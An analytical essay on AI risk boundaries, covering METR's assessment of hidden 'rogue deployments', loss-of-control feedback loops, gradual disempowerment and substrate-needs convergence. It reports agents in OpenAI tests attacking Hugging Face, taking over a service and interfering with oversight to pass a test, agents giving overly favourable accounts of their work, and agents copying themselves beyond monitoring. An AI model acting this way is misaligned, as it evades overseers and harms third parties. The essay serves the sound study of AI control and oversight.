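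METR studied what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' monitoring and safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

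The second half of that conclusion requires assessing the company. Tests of a model can measure its skill at hiding, but whether it would stay hidden also depends on who is looking and what they can see. METR therefore drew on evidence that model tests do not provide, including the companies' accounts of their monitoring and incident reports they had shared privately. One of METR's researchers also spent several weeks working inside Anthropic.

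Risk assessments usually cover a single model when it is publicly released, but developers use models internally before then. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so an assessment at its release would have come too late. METR considers periodic assessments of companies much more promising for risks from misaligned AI. These would cover internal models even if they are never released.

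Even so, the findings can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's agents built an early message board in May, the same month METR published its results for February and March. The reassuring part of the conclusion also assumes that the company investigates actively and treats a shutdown as a high priority. The risk therefore depends partly on whether a company would respond this way, as the June alert at OpenAI illustrates. To find out, an assessor would have to examine how the company handles real alerts.

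METR also depends on the companies for access. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but some companies have given it free use of their models. A company that disliked the results could presumably decline to take part next time.

### The boundaries side by side

| Analysis | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary | Harm considered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlucci and colleagues | One AI developer, with its coding agent, staff and code | Customers and society | Six losses to the developer | Imaginary company, reconstructed from public documents |
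| Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues | A monitoring agent, the officers it alerts and the staff who oversee it | Higher management, regulators, other AI systems | A bomb in a crowded area | Imaginary agency |
| Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues | A configured coding agent, its controls and the robots | The model as supplied, the law, the rest of the industry | Injuries to workers, and costs above $10 million | Imaginary company, with the team playing the roles |
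| METR | Four AI developers, with their internal agents and monitoring | Agents that other organisations run | Catastrophic risks from AI development | Real models and private information |

METR draws the boundary in nearly the same place as Carlucci and colleagues, at the edge of the developer, but METR looks for catastrophe while Carlucci and colleagues look for losses to the company. Where to put the boundary and whose losses to count are therefore separate decisions, and an analysis should state both. A developer could keep Carlucci and colleagues' boundary and control structure, add deaths and damage outside the company to their six losses, and then check whether their eight hazards still cover every loss.

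## What if the AI can change the organisation that controls it?

All four of these analyses put people above the AI, with instructions going down and reports coming up. They assume that the people who make the decisions stay much the same whatever the AI does. That assumption is safe for a chemical plant, which can't lobby a minister or mislead an inspector, though its owners may. A general-purpose AI can write to people, edit files and run programs, so it could in principle affect its users, its developer, the regulators and public opinion.

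Suppose the AI agent in our managed building sends the manager a weekly summary of the tenants' messages. The manager also asks it to draft the report that the owners will use to decide whether to keep the agent. An STPA diagram would show both documents as feedback, but the agent also influences the manager and the owners through them. Analysts who treat them only as feedback may check that the summary is punctual and accurate without asking how a year of such summaries affects the manager's judgement. The model should include the organisation both as the machine's controller and as something the machine can change.

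### How each part of a controller can degrade

A 2026 essay about losing control of AI, *Engineering a Safer World*, borrows its title from Leveson's book and applies her approach to this problem. Its author modelled such risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024. The essay's starting point is that every controller has to sense, understand, decide and act, and that each of these can degrade. The last column of this table sorts the author's hopes for AI under the same four headings:

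| What a controller must do | How it can degrade | How AI might strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Someone falsifies the logs that a company relies on, or an agent copies itself to computers that the company doesn't monitor | Forensic tools that trace which AI did what |
| Understand | A regulator has too few people to analyse a fast-moving technology | Forecasting tools, and AI help with studying the inner workings of models |
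| Decide | Lobbyists win over a regulator that knows enough to act | Tools for public debate and resolving conflicts, and assistants that protect people from manipulation |
| Act | The public loses the economic or political power to apply pressure, or an AI has made too many copies of itself to switch off | Tools that help people coordinate |

Most of these remedies help people know more or decide better, but few give anyone more power to act. They also depend on AI that people can trust with the job. For example, a forensic tool built on the same model as the agent it investigates may share that agent's faults.

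The essay describes loss of control as a process in which a breach at one level makes further breaches easier. It might begin with an agent's escape from a test, a court ruling, a rash decision to deploy a model, or legislators' failure to pass a law in time. Regulators are often slow to repair the damage. Leveson prefers that company managers take responsibility for safety, with governments stepping in if they don't, but she also warns that standards can take years to change.

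Such losses can build on one another, as an invented example shows. Suppose agents submit 100 unsafe changes to a company's code each month, and reviewers miss 2 per cent of them. Each missed change slightly damages the review tools, adding 0.1 percentage points to the share that reviewers miss. That share therefore grows by a tenth every month and passes 6 per cent within a year. A monthly audit that cuts the share by a fifth would more than offset this growth. But if the agents do three times as much work, and so submit 300 unsafe changes a month, the share grows by 30 per cent a month without the audit and by 4 per cent with it. With the audit, the loop gain has risen from 0.88 to 1.04 only because the agents do more work.

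The essay proposes mechanisms but gives few real cases, and it doesn't estimate how strong any of these loops is. It also covers several different ways an AI could weaken its overseers, and each needs its own evidence.

### The AI acts against its overseers

An agent might leave complaints out of its summary so that the manager doesn't switch it off. The closest real cases come from the OpenAI tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in those tests also took over one of OpenAI's own services. OpenAI had trained the model used by most of these agents during the time an earlier message board existed, so one loss of control may have contributed to the next.

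But the agents interfered with oversight while trying to pass a test. This is bad, though different from an AI setting out to weaken its regulators. The 2026 essay lists propaganda and lobbying among its vicious cycles without giving a case in which an AI did either on its own initiative.

### People come to rely on the AI

A manager who has found the agent's summaries accurate for a year may stop visiting the rooms. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the agent is honest. The Tempe crash involved the same automation complacency, but here the manager relies on the AI to describe the situation as well as to handle it.

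Even METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. They noticed and disclosed its errors, but an overseer with less time might have missed them.

Some AI researchers now direct far more work than they could read. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. They need an account of what the agents did, but the agents often supply it themselves and may make it too favourable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers that AI cannot yet do so but will claim that it can.

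These examples show that people depend on AI to oversee AI, but they don't measure how much better or worse the overseers' judgement has become as a result.

### Automation removes the people who would have noticed

The building's owners might also dismiss the caretaker, who used to notice cold corridors while changing light bulbs. Noticing them was never in the job description, so nobody thinks to give the agent that task.

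The essay describes this effect as underrated in AI development. When fewer people take part in research, there are fewer potential whistleblowers and less scrutiny from colleagues. A small group can also keep a secret more easily, and is easier to corrupt or coerce. Even if the AI behaves perfectly, the people who remain may misbehave.

Udinmwen reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 showing that agents complete, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that last two to four hours. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a trained model. OpenAI adds that people are still central to AI development. But watching a training run also gives a person a good chance to notice something odd, so the agents are doing best at work that matters for oversight.

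Agents did much worse when researchers asked them for original work. Owen and Bye tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as a published human technique that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day. Their own AI reviews identified many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

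Those results are consistent with OpenAI's figures, since a project can fail even if agents can do many of the tasks in it. They may also soon be out of date. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that AI will take over AI research from end to end.

Oversight could suffer well before then. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. If a company with 5,000 employees adds agents that do the work of 95,000 more, people do a twentieth of the work, even if the company has dismissed nobody, and no human sees most of what happens there.

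But more witnesses are not always enough. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of message boards that others in the company had seen. The evidence for this route is also indirect, because the figures measure which tasks agents can do rather than what went unnoticed after people stopped doing those tasks.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

If oversight can weaken in small steps, a catastrophe need not begin with a dramatic event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover, into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event causes one of these outcomes. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

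The two differ in where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it develops:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems, each causing local damage |
| Spread | To every important part of society | Through particular groups of connected institutions |
| Development | Fast, and always in the same direction | Slow, with partial recoveries, until society passes a threshold |

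Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust makes it hard for governments to restore order or work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

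Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast, but weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since most of those economies recovered. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions, and answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring. This reply proposes research more than it resolves the objection, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate the necessary models.

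The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks affects where analysts should put the boundary. A boundary around one developer may be wide enough to study a decisive risk that starts there, but it would miss an accumulative risk, because each developer's contribution could look tolerable by itself. Kasirzadeh proposes managing decisive risks through central control of the most advanced AI, and accumulative risks through a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data.

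### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a path that needs no cyberattack or other trigger. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
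3. If AI does this work instead, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying, and new laws can then make automation more profitable.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually unable to meet their basic needs.

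Aligning every model with its user's wishes would not be enough to keep people in control. Even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked and none sought power, firms and governments that keep people in charge could still lose out to those that don't.

The argument depends most on the second step, the claim that being needed protects people. Kulveit and colleagues support it with "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue, so they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't establish that a state which stops needing its citizens will turn against them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may outlast the conditions that produced them.

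Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state corrects a bad economy, it can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI companies, people can still buy food. But they now depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 study that turns this scenario into a flowchart, recommends managing much of the risk in this way, by steering how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a reason to ask who would control the payments.

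They propose measuring the drift, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it. In their view, nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

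*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual accounts and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is a particular problem for Kasirzadeh's account, because a world of blackouts and wars might not be able to keep building better AI.

### The case that institutions will adapt

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society about as much and as slowly as electricity did. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations as separate stages. Methods can improve suddenly, but the later stages take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used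 generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experiences like this make organisations cautious, which gives regulators time to catch up.

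Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are many ways to control AI besides making it well-behaved or having a person approve every action. Companies can audit it, limit its access to what it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it at a set threshold. They predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. One of their examples is Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit after the Tempe crash. They concede that market forces failed with social media, where proving that a product caused the harm is much harder.

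Like Kasirzadeh, they worry more about gradual harms such as inequality and the erosion of trust than about a sudden takeover. But they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

### How both views fared in 2026

Slow diffusion described the wider economy well. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026) cites the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of the American figures, which showed average growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. On that evidence, Kulveit and colleagues' third step had not happened on a large scale.

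But figures like these can't refute them, because their milder scenario includes strong growth and apparent prosperity, and in the model they use as an illustration, wages rise before they collapse. It is a weakness of the theory that ordinary economic statistics can't easily test it, and this is why their proposed measures of AI's share of income and decisions would be valuable.

Slow diffusion offers less protection inside an AI developer, because the company that oversees a new model is usually also its first user. Narayanan recognises part of this in the July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, which notes that the need to adapt has reached software engineers and AI researchers before other professions. The 2025 essay also places AI's risks mainly in deployment rather than development, but OpenAI was still testing the agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

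Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that a system that broke rules to complete a simple task would immediately be shut down and redesigned. OpenAI responded more slowly. It let a run continue after the June alert and deactivated the research model only after the attack.

On the other hand, Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents two days after the main attack began, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Outside investigators then published what happened, and Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found further incidents. People knew more about these agents in August than in June, whereas a vicious cycle like the one the 2026 essay describes would have left them knowing less. METR's finding that a determined company could still shut down a large rogue deployment also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, at least for early 2026.

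Governments adapted less well. Kapoor and Narayanan want them to invest in resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids, and admit that the American government's efforts had been underwhelming as of May. They also accept that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Narayanan now says that the "normal technology" view holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. But even without such a break, automation can remove the people who would notice a problem, as soon as agents do more work than the remaining staff can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more people will work on controlling AI. Checking this would require the companies where it would happen first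 to publish how many of their employees review agents' work and how much of that work a person looks at.

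## Does feedback through the environment set a limit to the control of very capable AI?

Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, and Ellen's mentor, the philosopher Forrest Landry, argue that nobody can control a very capable AI, including the AI itself. In their view, even an AI that started with good aims would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, because its effects on the world would feed back and change the AI in ways it could neither foresee nor correct. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material something is made of and the needs are those of machines.

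### The argument in nine steps

The argument concerns an AI that maintains itself, repairing and replacing its own hardware as well as its software. No such AI exists yet, since people still build the chips and power stations. Will Petillo sets out the steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit. In simpler words, they are:

1. Any system, however intelligent, can sense, model and influence only part of its surroundings.
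2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects that it did not foresee.
3. Because of some of these effects, parts of the machinery will favour growth more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own growth therefore gradually replace the others.
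7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines that sustain themselves have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI will therefore expand until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever its first goals were.

A fully automated company might make and maintain its own servers. If an update happened to make some of them draw more cooling water than planned, those servers would overheat less and last longer. After some years most servers would run the update and the town downstream would be short of water, though neither a person nor the company's AI had planned this. Ellen and Landry's argument requires only parts that vary, persist and get copied. The better-known instrumental convergence argument, that an AI would seek resources because they help with almost any goal, requires an AI that plans.

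Petillo points out that variation could arise without random mutations, through newly learned code, small differences in how hardware is assembled, or old parts connected in a new way. Landry estimates that the whole process would take less than 500 years, partly because code spreads quickly and factories can make new hardware within months. The loop resembles niche construction in biology, except that the niche would suit machines.

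Petillo treats it as uncontroversial that machines and life are incompatible, since manufacturers make silicon wafers at temperatures and with chemicals that would kill a person. But they do so inside factories, with people living nearby. The conclusion follows only if the machines spread those conditions without limit. In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, another post on the argument, a reader objected that extinction wasn't logically necessary, because the machines would have the rest of the solar system to use. Ellen replied that the objection was about what robots decide to do, whereas the argument is about physical effects that the AI mostly doesn't track. The argument therefore depends on whether the AI, or anyone else, could track and correct enough of those effects.

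### What Ashby's law proves

The closest established result is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of different states that something can be in. Suppose the heater in our managed building has three settings and there are four kinds of night. The room then reaches these temperatures, in degrees Celsius:

| Disturbance | Heater off | Heater on low | Heater on high |
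|---|---|---|---|
| Mild night | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| Cool night | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| Cold night | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Freezing night | 11 | 14 | 17 |

No temperature appears twice in the same column, so each setting produces exactly 20 degrees on only one kind of night. Three settings can deal with three kinds of night at most, and on a freezing night the best the heater can do is 17. Whenever no outcome repeats within a column, the law is:

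number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Here that is 4 ÷ 3, so there must be at least two different outcomes. A more intelligent thermostat would face the same limit. It would also need information about the kind of night, because it would have to choose a different setting each time.

An AI with a finite set of actions can't hold everything in the world at a chosen value. This limit on regulators supports the first step of Ellen and Landry's argument.

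But the limit depends on which outcomes we count as different. If the tenant is comfortable anywhere between 17 and 23 degrees, the heater needs only two settings, off on mild nights and high on all the others. If the only requirement is that the room never falls below 17, the heater can stay on high all winter, with no information about the weather. When we sort outcomes into "safe" and "unsafe", the same outcome appears several times in a column, and the formula no longer applies. The law therefore doesn't show that an AI would have too few responses to keep people safe, and it doesn't cover selection.

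It doesn't show that people would be safe, either. A controller can have enough responses and still pick the wrong ones. And on a night three degrees colder than any in the table, the room would fall to 14 degrees even on the high setting. Ellen and Landry worry mostly about disturbances like this, which the table doesn't include.

### Harm from AI that does what people asked

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reaches a less drastic conclusion without relying on selection or self-maintaining machines. It argues that people cannot define alignment well or guarantee it in an open-ended world, and that alignment would not be enough even if they could. The last claim rests on the idea that AI systems change their surroundings, so an action that is acceptable by itself can start a chain of effects that nobody intended.

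Großmann's main example of such a loop is the work by Ensign and colleagues on police patrols and crime records. Two other examples involve thresholds and effort. In the first, a hypothetical small group of hackers would normally give up on a target because it runs unfamiliar software, but an AI explains how the software is built, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each request is permissible, but together they make the attack feasible. In the second, anybody could always send a public body hundreds of comments or applications, but hardly anyone did because it took so long. AI makes this so quick that the submissions can overwhelm an office that relies on people to read them.

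AI could also change the standard people judge it by. Großmann calls this performative target shift, named after performative prediction. If years of using AI make people more willing to let it act on its own authority, an evaluator will later approve of behaviour that people would have rejected at the start.

The experimental evidence is about groups of agents. In one study that Großmann cites, organisations of agents were built from models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions did worse on ethical criteria. In another, private communication could lead agents with a shared cooperative objective to pursue conflicting goals. Großmann concludes that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a guarantee about each agent doesn't extend to the group, and a guarantee about the group doesn't extend to its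 interactions with institutions and markets.

These studies don't quite establish that aligned systems cause harm. Großmann acknowledges that they use different notions of alignment and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The policing software wasn't aligned in any strict sense either, since it sent patrols to the wrong places.

These harms don't prove that an AI was misaligned, even if one might expect an AI that really shared our values to foresee and avoid them. As Großmann convincingly argues, the word "misalignment" explains nothing if it covers every bad outcome, so people have to fix the target in advance and judge an action by what anybody could have known at the time. By that standard, an aligned AI can do harm, as a careful doctor can.

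Großmann still thinks alignment research is useful and recommends that developers and institutions keep watching for harm and respond quickly when they find it. That advice depends on people being able to notice the damage and repair it. Ellen and Landry deny that people could do this with an AI that maintains itself, but their critics have given several reasons to doubt them.

### Do controllers have to track every effect?

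The automated company could protect the town by metering the water and capping the total, without tracing every consequence of every update. The meter would show if an update pushed consumption over the cap, even if nobody understood how the update worked. A limit on one quantity can hold even when a forecast of the whole system would fail, as in the logistic map.

Ellen considers quantities like temperature and pressure misleading because they are easy to measure and control. Human bodies depend on countless other conditions, and Ellen expects most of the effects that matter to fall outside anything a control system was built to detect. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of the argument adds that deciding what a model can safely leave out is a separate problem from making the model accurate. The defender's example is the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel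 in flight, even though Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this and two earlier crashes had already made everyone more careful.

The history of the ozone layer gives some support to both sides. Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 as safe chemicals for refrigerators, and chemists didn't warn that they could destroy ozone until 1974. For more than 40 years, nobody had ozone on their list of things to monitor when using CFCs. But governments didn't need a model of everything CFCs do to agree in 1987 to restrict production. An incomplete list is tolerable if people discover what is missing while they can still reverse the damage. A very capable AI might discover what is missing sooner, but it might also do the damage faster.

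### Can layers of checking keep errors small?

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has discussed the argument with Ellen at length, explained on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that if processes have error rates below a certain threshold, several of them can be combined into one that makes far fewer errors. He thinks something like this might happen with AI.

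Suppose three checkers decide by majority vote, and each independently makes the wrong decision 1 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time. If three such groups then voted, their majority would be wrong less than once in three million decisions. But if each checker were wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority of three would be wrong 65 per cent of the time, so adding layers of voting helps only when the individual checkers are already fairly good.

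Ellen agrees that error correction works for individual bits of data, and that backups work well in aviation, where the code doesn't keep changing, but doubts that this extends to higher levels. A computer can detect a flipped bit by comparing copies, but it is much harder to define an error in a large neural network or an automated economy. Correcting errors at one level also does little to correct them at the next. For example, data can be transmitted perfectly and still contain a virus.

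The calculation also assumes that the checkers fail independently, but copies of one AI model may fail together. If they share a blind spot that matters once in a thousand decisions, no number of extra copies will bring the error rate below 0.1 per cent. To go lower, a company would need checkers that work on different principles, such as the water meter, which responds to the water rather than to the software.

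### Could the AI restrain itself?

Critics also ask why an intelligent AI that wanted to protect people would let this happen. One commenter on Petillo's post wrote that the argument seemed to assume an "incompetent superintelligence" that hadn't put enough effort into monitoring itself. Another, Dakara, suggested ways around several of the steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* An AI that accepted the argument could stop using machinery that modifies itself, merge its parts so that they didn't compete, or leave for a distant galaxy. Dakara also notes that people have fewer children than they did a century ago, although evolution favours reproduction, so intelligent creatures can resist selection to some extent.

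Petillo asks at what point an AI that gives up so much stops being a superintelligence. If it limits itself, somebody else may build one that doesn't, and stopping them would take the power it had given up. An AI still inside a laboratory could persuade its developers not to continue, but one already running much of the world might make things worse by shutting down, because the parts hardest to switch off would remain.

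Ellen also objects to the idea of an AI immune system. Animals evolved immune systems because those that had them survived more often. A safeguard that protects people would do nothing for the machinery's own survival and might slow its growth, so selection would tend to remove it. This is the best of the authors' answers, because it explains why a safeguard might decay even if it worked well at first. The objection is weaker if people, or an AI that cares about them, continue to decide which machines get built. For thousands of years, farmers have kept sheep that would do badly in the wild, because the farmers choose which sheep breed.

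Dakara's suggestions also point to a practical precaution, which is for people to keep making some essential part of the machinery, such as the chips. The argument would then not apply, because it concerns only machinery that no longer needs people. Gradual disempowerment raises the question of whether people would keep making that part under commercial pressure.

### How fast would selection work?

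Neither Petillo's nine steps nor Landry's estimate of 500 years includes a measured rate, and the conclusion depends heavily on rates. Suppose a harmful variant multiplies 5 per cent faster each month than other software, audits remove 10 per cent of its copies a month, and new copies equal to 0.01 per cent of all software arise each month by accident. While the variant is rare, its share of the software follows this rule:

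next share = 1.05 × 0.90 × share + 0.01%

The share settles at about 0.18 per cent. If the audits remove only 4 per cent, the multiplier is 1.008 and the variant slowly takes over. Selection is present in both cases, so showing that it exists does not show that it outweighs the audits.

Ellen and Landry have a good reply to this, which is that audits catch some variants less often than others, and the variants that spread will be the ones the audits miss. A variant that nobody removes, with the same advantage of 5 per cent a month, would grow from one part in a million to half of all the software in about 24 years. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent a month, the same growth would take more than 1,100 years. The average detection rate is therefore not very informative, and a developer should worry more about the variants that are hardest to detect.

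But a variant that escapes the audits can still be found through its effects. To harm people, it must change something they need, such as their water. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to stay hidden from the auditors and also leave every monitored quantity within its limits until the damage was irreversible. That is possible, as CFCs came uncomfortably close to showing, but this claim is much narrower than the claim that a controller can't foresee every effect.

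In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (Remmelt, 2025), Ellen answers critics who expect a clever controller to beat a blind process like evolution. Ellen argues that a control program runs only on the computers and the devices attached to them, whereas evolution acts through every physical interaction between the machinery and its environment. Control therefore can't beat evolution everywhere, even if evolution seems less intelligent. That seems right, but people need control to win only where their survival is at stake, and Ellen has not shown how many of these interactions affect it.

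### The premise that decides the dispute

Both sides agree that the fifth step matters most. This is the claim that an AI needs more control than any system can have. Someone can accept that prediction is imperfect, side effects are inevitable and selection occurs, and still reject the conclusion by rejecting this step.

*The convergent dynamic we missed*, a shorter version of the argument, puts the claim in absolute terms: no control loop inside the AI could correct the feedback loops that may form outside it. Petillo has offered a simple formula for the idea:

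y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, which is positive when the effect is good. The exponent a represents how quickly control improves with capability, and b represents how quickly the amount that needs controlling grows. With a = 1 and b = 2, an AI of capability 2 has an effect of −2. Swapping the exponents gives +2. The formula makes the disagreement clear but can't settle it, because nobody has measured a or b. Petillo acknowledges not knowing how to prove that b is larger.

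Ellen thinks so because a more intelligent AI has more components, and the number of possible interactions between them grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. But engineers routinely prevent most of these interactions by dividing a system into modules that communicate through a few channels. They can't prevent every physical side effect this way, so the argument has some force, but it doesn't establish that b must exceed a.

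### What would count as a proof?

When a reader asked where to find the proof of the fifth step, Ellen asked for patience and replied that there was no point in presenting the formal reasoning until people understood the overall argument. The fifth step is a conjecture until critics can see the proof and check it, even though new mathematics can take experts years to absorb.

Landry also appeals to a theorem from computer science that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it has a given property. Großmann cites related results, including one from 2021 that for sufficiently expressive systems, no monitor can always decide whether an action will cause harm. Großmann points out that these are worst-case results, which don't imply that every restricted system is hard to check. For example, anybody can verify that a program which adds two numbers will eventually stop, even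 though no program can decide this for every program. Developers can choose to build systems they can check, although a system that keeps learning from an open world may not be one of them.

Ellen compares safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can rule out such machines because they can measure energy going in and coming out, but the fifth step compares two amounts of control without giving a unit for either. A proof would need such a unit, a precise description of the machines it covers, and a demonstration that for all of them some condition necessary for human life fails within a stated time. Because the claim covers every possible system, a single self-maintaining system, even a small one, would refute it if its drift were proven to stay within safe limits.

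### What could researchers measure?

Researchers could study some of the rates in software. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes Tierra and Avida, two programs in which small pieces of code copy themselves with mutations and compete. Researchers have used them to study how parasites and arms races evolve. An experimenter could add a controller that removes copies with a forbidden behaviour, then make the population larger and more varied and record how much more computing the controller needs. If the computing needed always grew faster than the population, that would support the fifth step. If it grew more slowly, Ellen and Landry would have to explain why the physical world is different.

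They could explain this by noting that Avida's programs run in a sealed digital world, with none of the physical side effects that concern them most. Both sides could use another result from Avida. When researchers made selection act on groups, pieces of code that had been independent became specialised parts of a larger unit. So selection among parts doesn't always break up a system. The parts came to serve the group, though nothing in the experiment made the group serve anyone outside it.

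AI developers could collect more direct evidence by planting harmless changes in their own codebases, each making an agent's software slightly more likely to persist or be copied. They could then measure how quickly the changes spread, how many the reviewers remove, and how long the rest go unnoticed. The results would come from systems that people still maintain, so they couldn't confirm a forecast about machines that no longer need people. But they would replace the invented 5 and 10 per cent in the calculation above with measured values.

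## How wide should the boundary be?

A hospital or company that has to decide this month whether to use an AI system can't wait for experiments like these, and it can't model everything the system might affect, so it has to choose a boundary. There are at least four rules for choosing one, and they can give different boundaries for the same system.

### A ranking system for hospital appointments

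Suppose a heart clinic can see 100 new patients a week. Family doctors send it referral letters, an AI model ranks the patients by urgency, and clerks book appointments from the top of the list. Specialists can move a patient up. A regional health authority decides how many appointments to fund. The loss is that a patient becomes seriously ill while waiting for an appointment that would have prevented the illness.

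If 100 letters arrive each week, everyone gets an appointment within days and the order hardly matters. If 120 arrive, 20 patients a week go unseen, or 1,040 after a year. The clerks never reach the bottom sixth of the list as long as more urgent letters keep coming, so a ranking error that would have been harmless at 100 letters a week could kill someone.

There is also a feedback loop. Family doctors notice that the clinic sees patients sooner if the letter says they are "rapidly getting worse", so more doctors use the phrase. Patients with plainly worded letters then wait longer, which gives their doctors a reason to use it too.

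Engineers can't decide how to treat heart disease, but *Safety III* (2026) argues that the process of delivering care is a proper subject for engineering because people design it.

### Four rules for the same clinic

One rule is to draw the boundary around what the designers can control. Leveson and Thomas justify this rule on the grounds that engineers want to remove hazards or reduce their effects, and need some control to do that. If the clinic's software supplier does the analysis, the boundary includes the model, the referral form and the booking screen, but not the number of appointments.

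Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded cognitive systems engineering, treat people and their tools as one "joint cognitive system". Baxter explains in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* that the boundary of such a system depends on its purpose and on the focus of the analysis, and that analysts have to make it explicit. Hollnagel and Woods's working rule is to include whatever matters to the joint system's ability to do its job and is within its control. The clinic's job is to see patients before they get worse. Clerks can refill cancelled appointments and specialists can hold an extra evening session, so both groups are inside the boundary, even though the software supplier controls neither.

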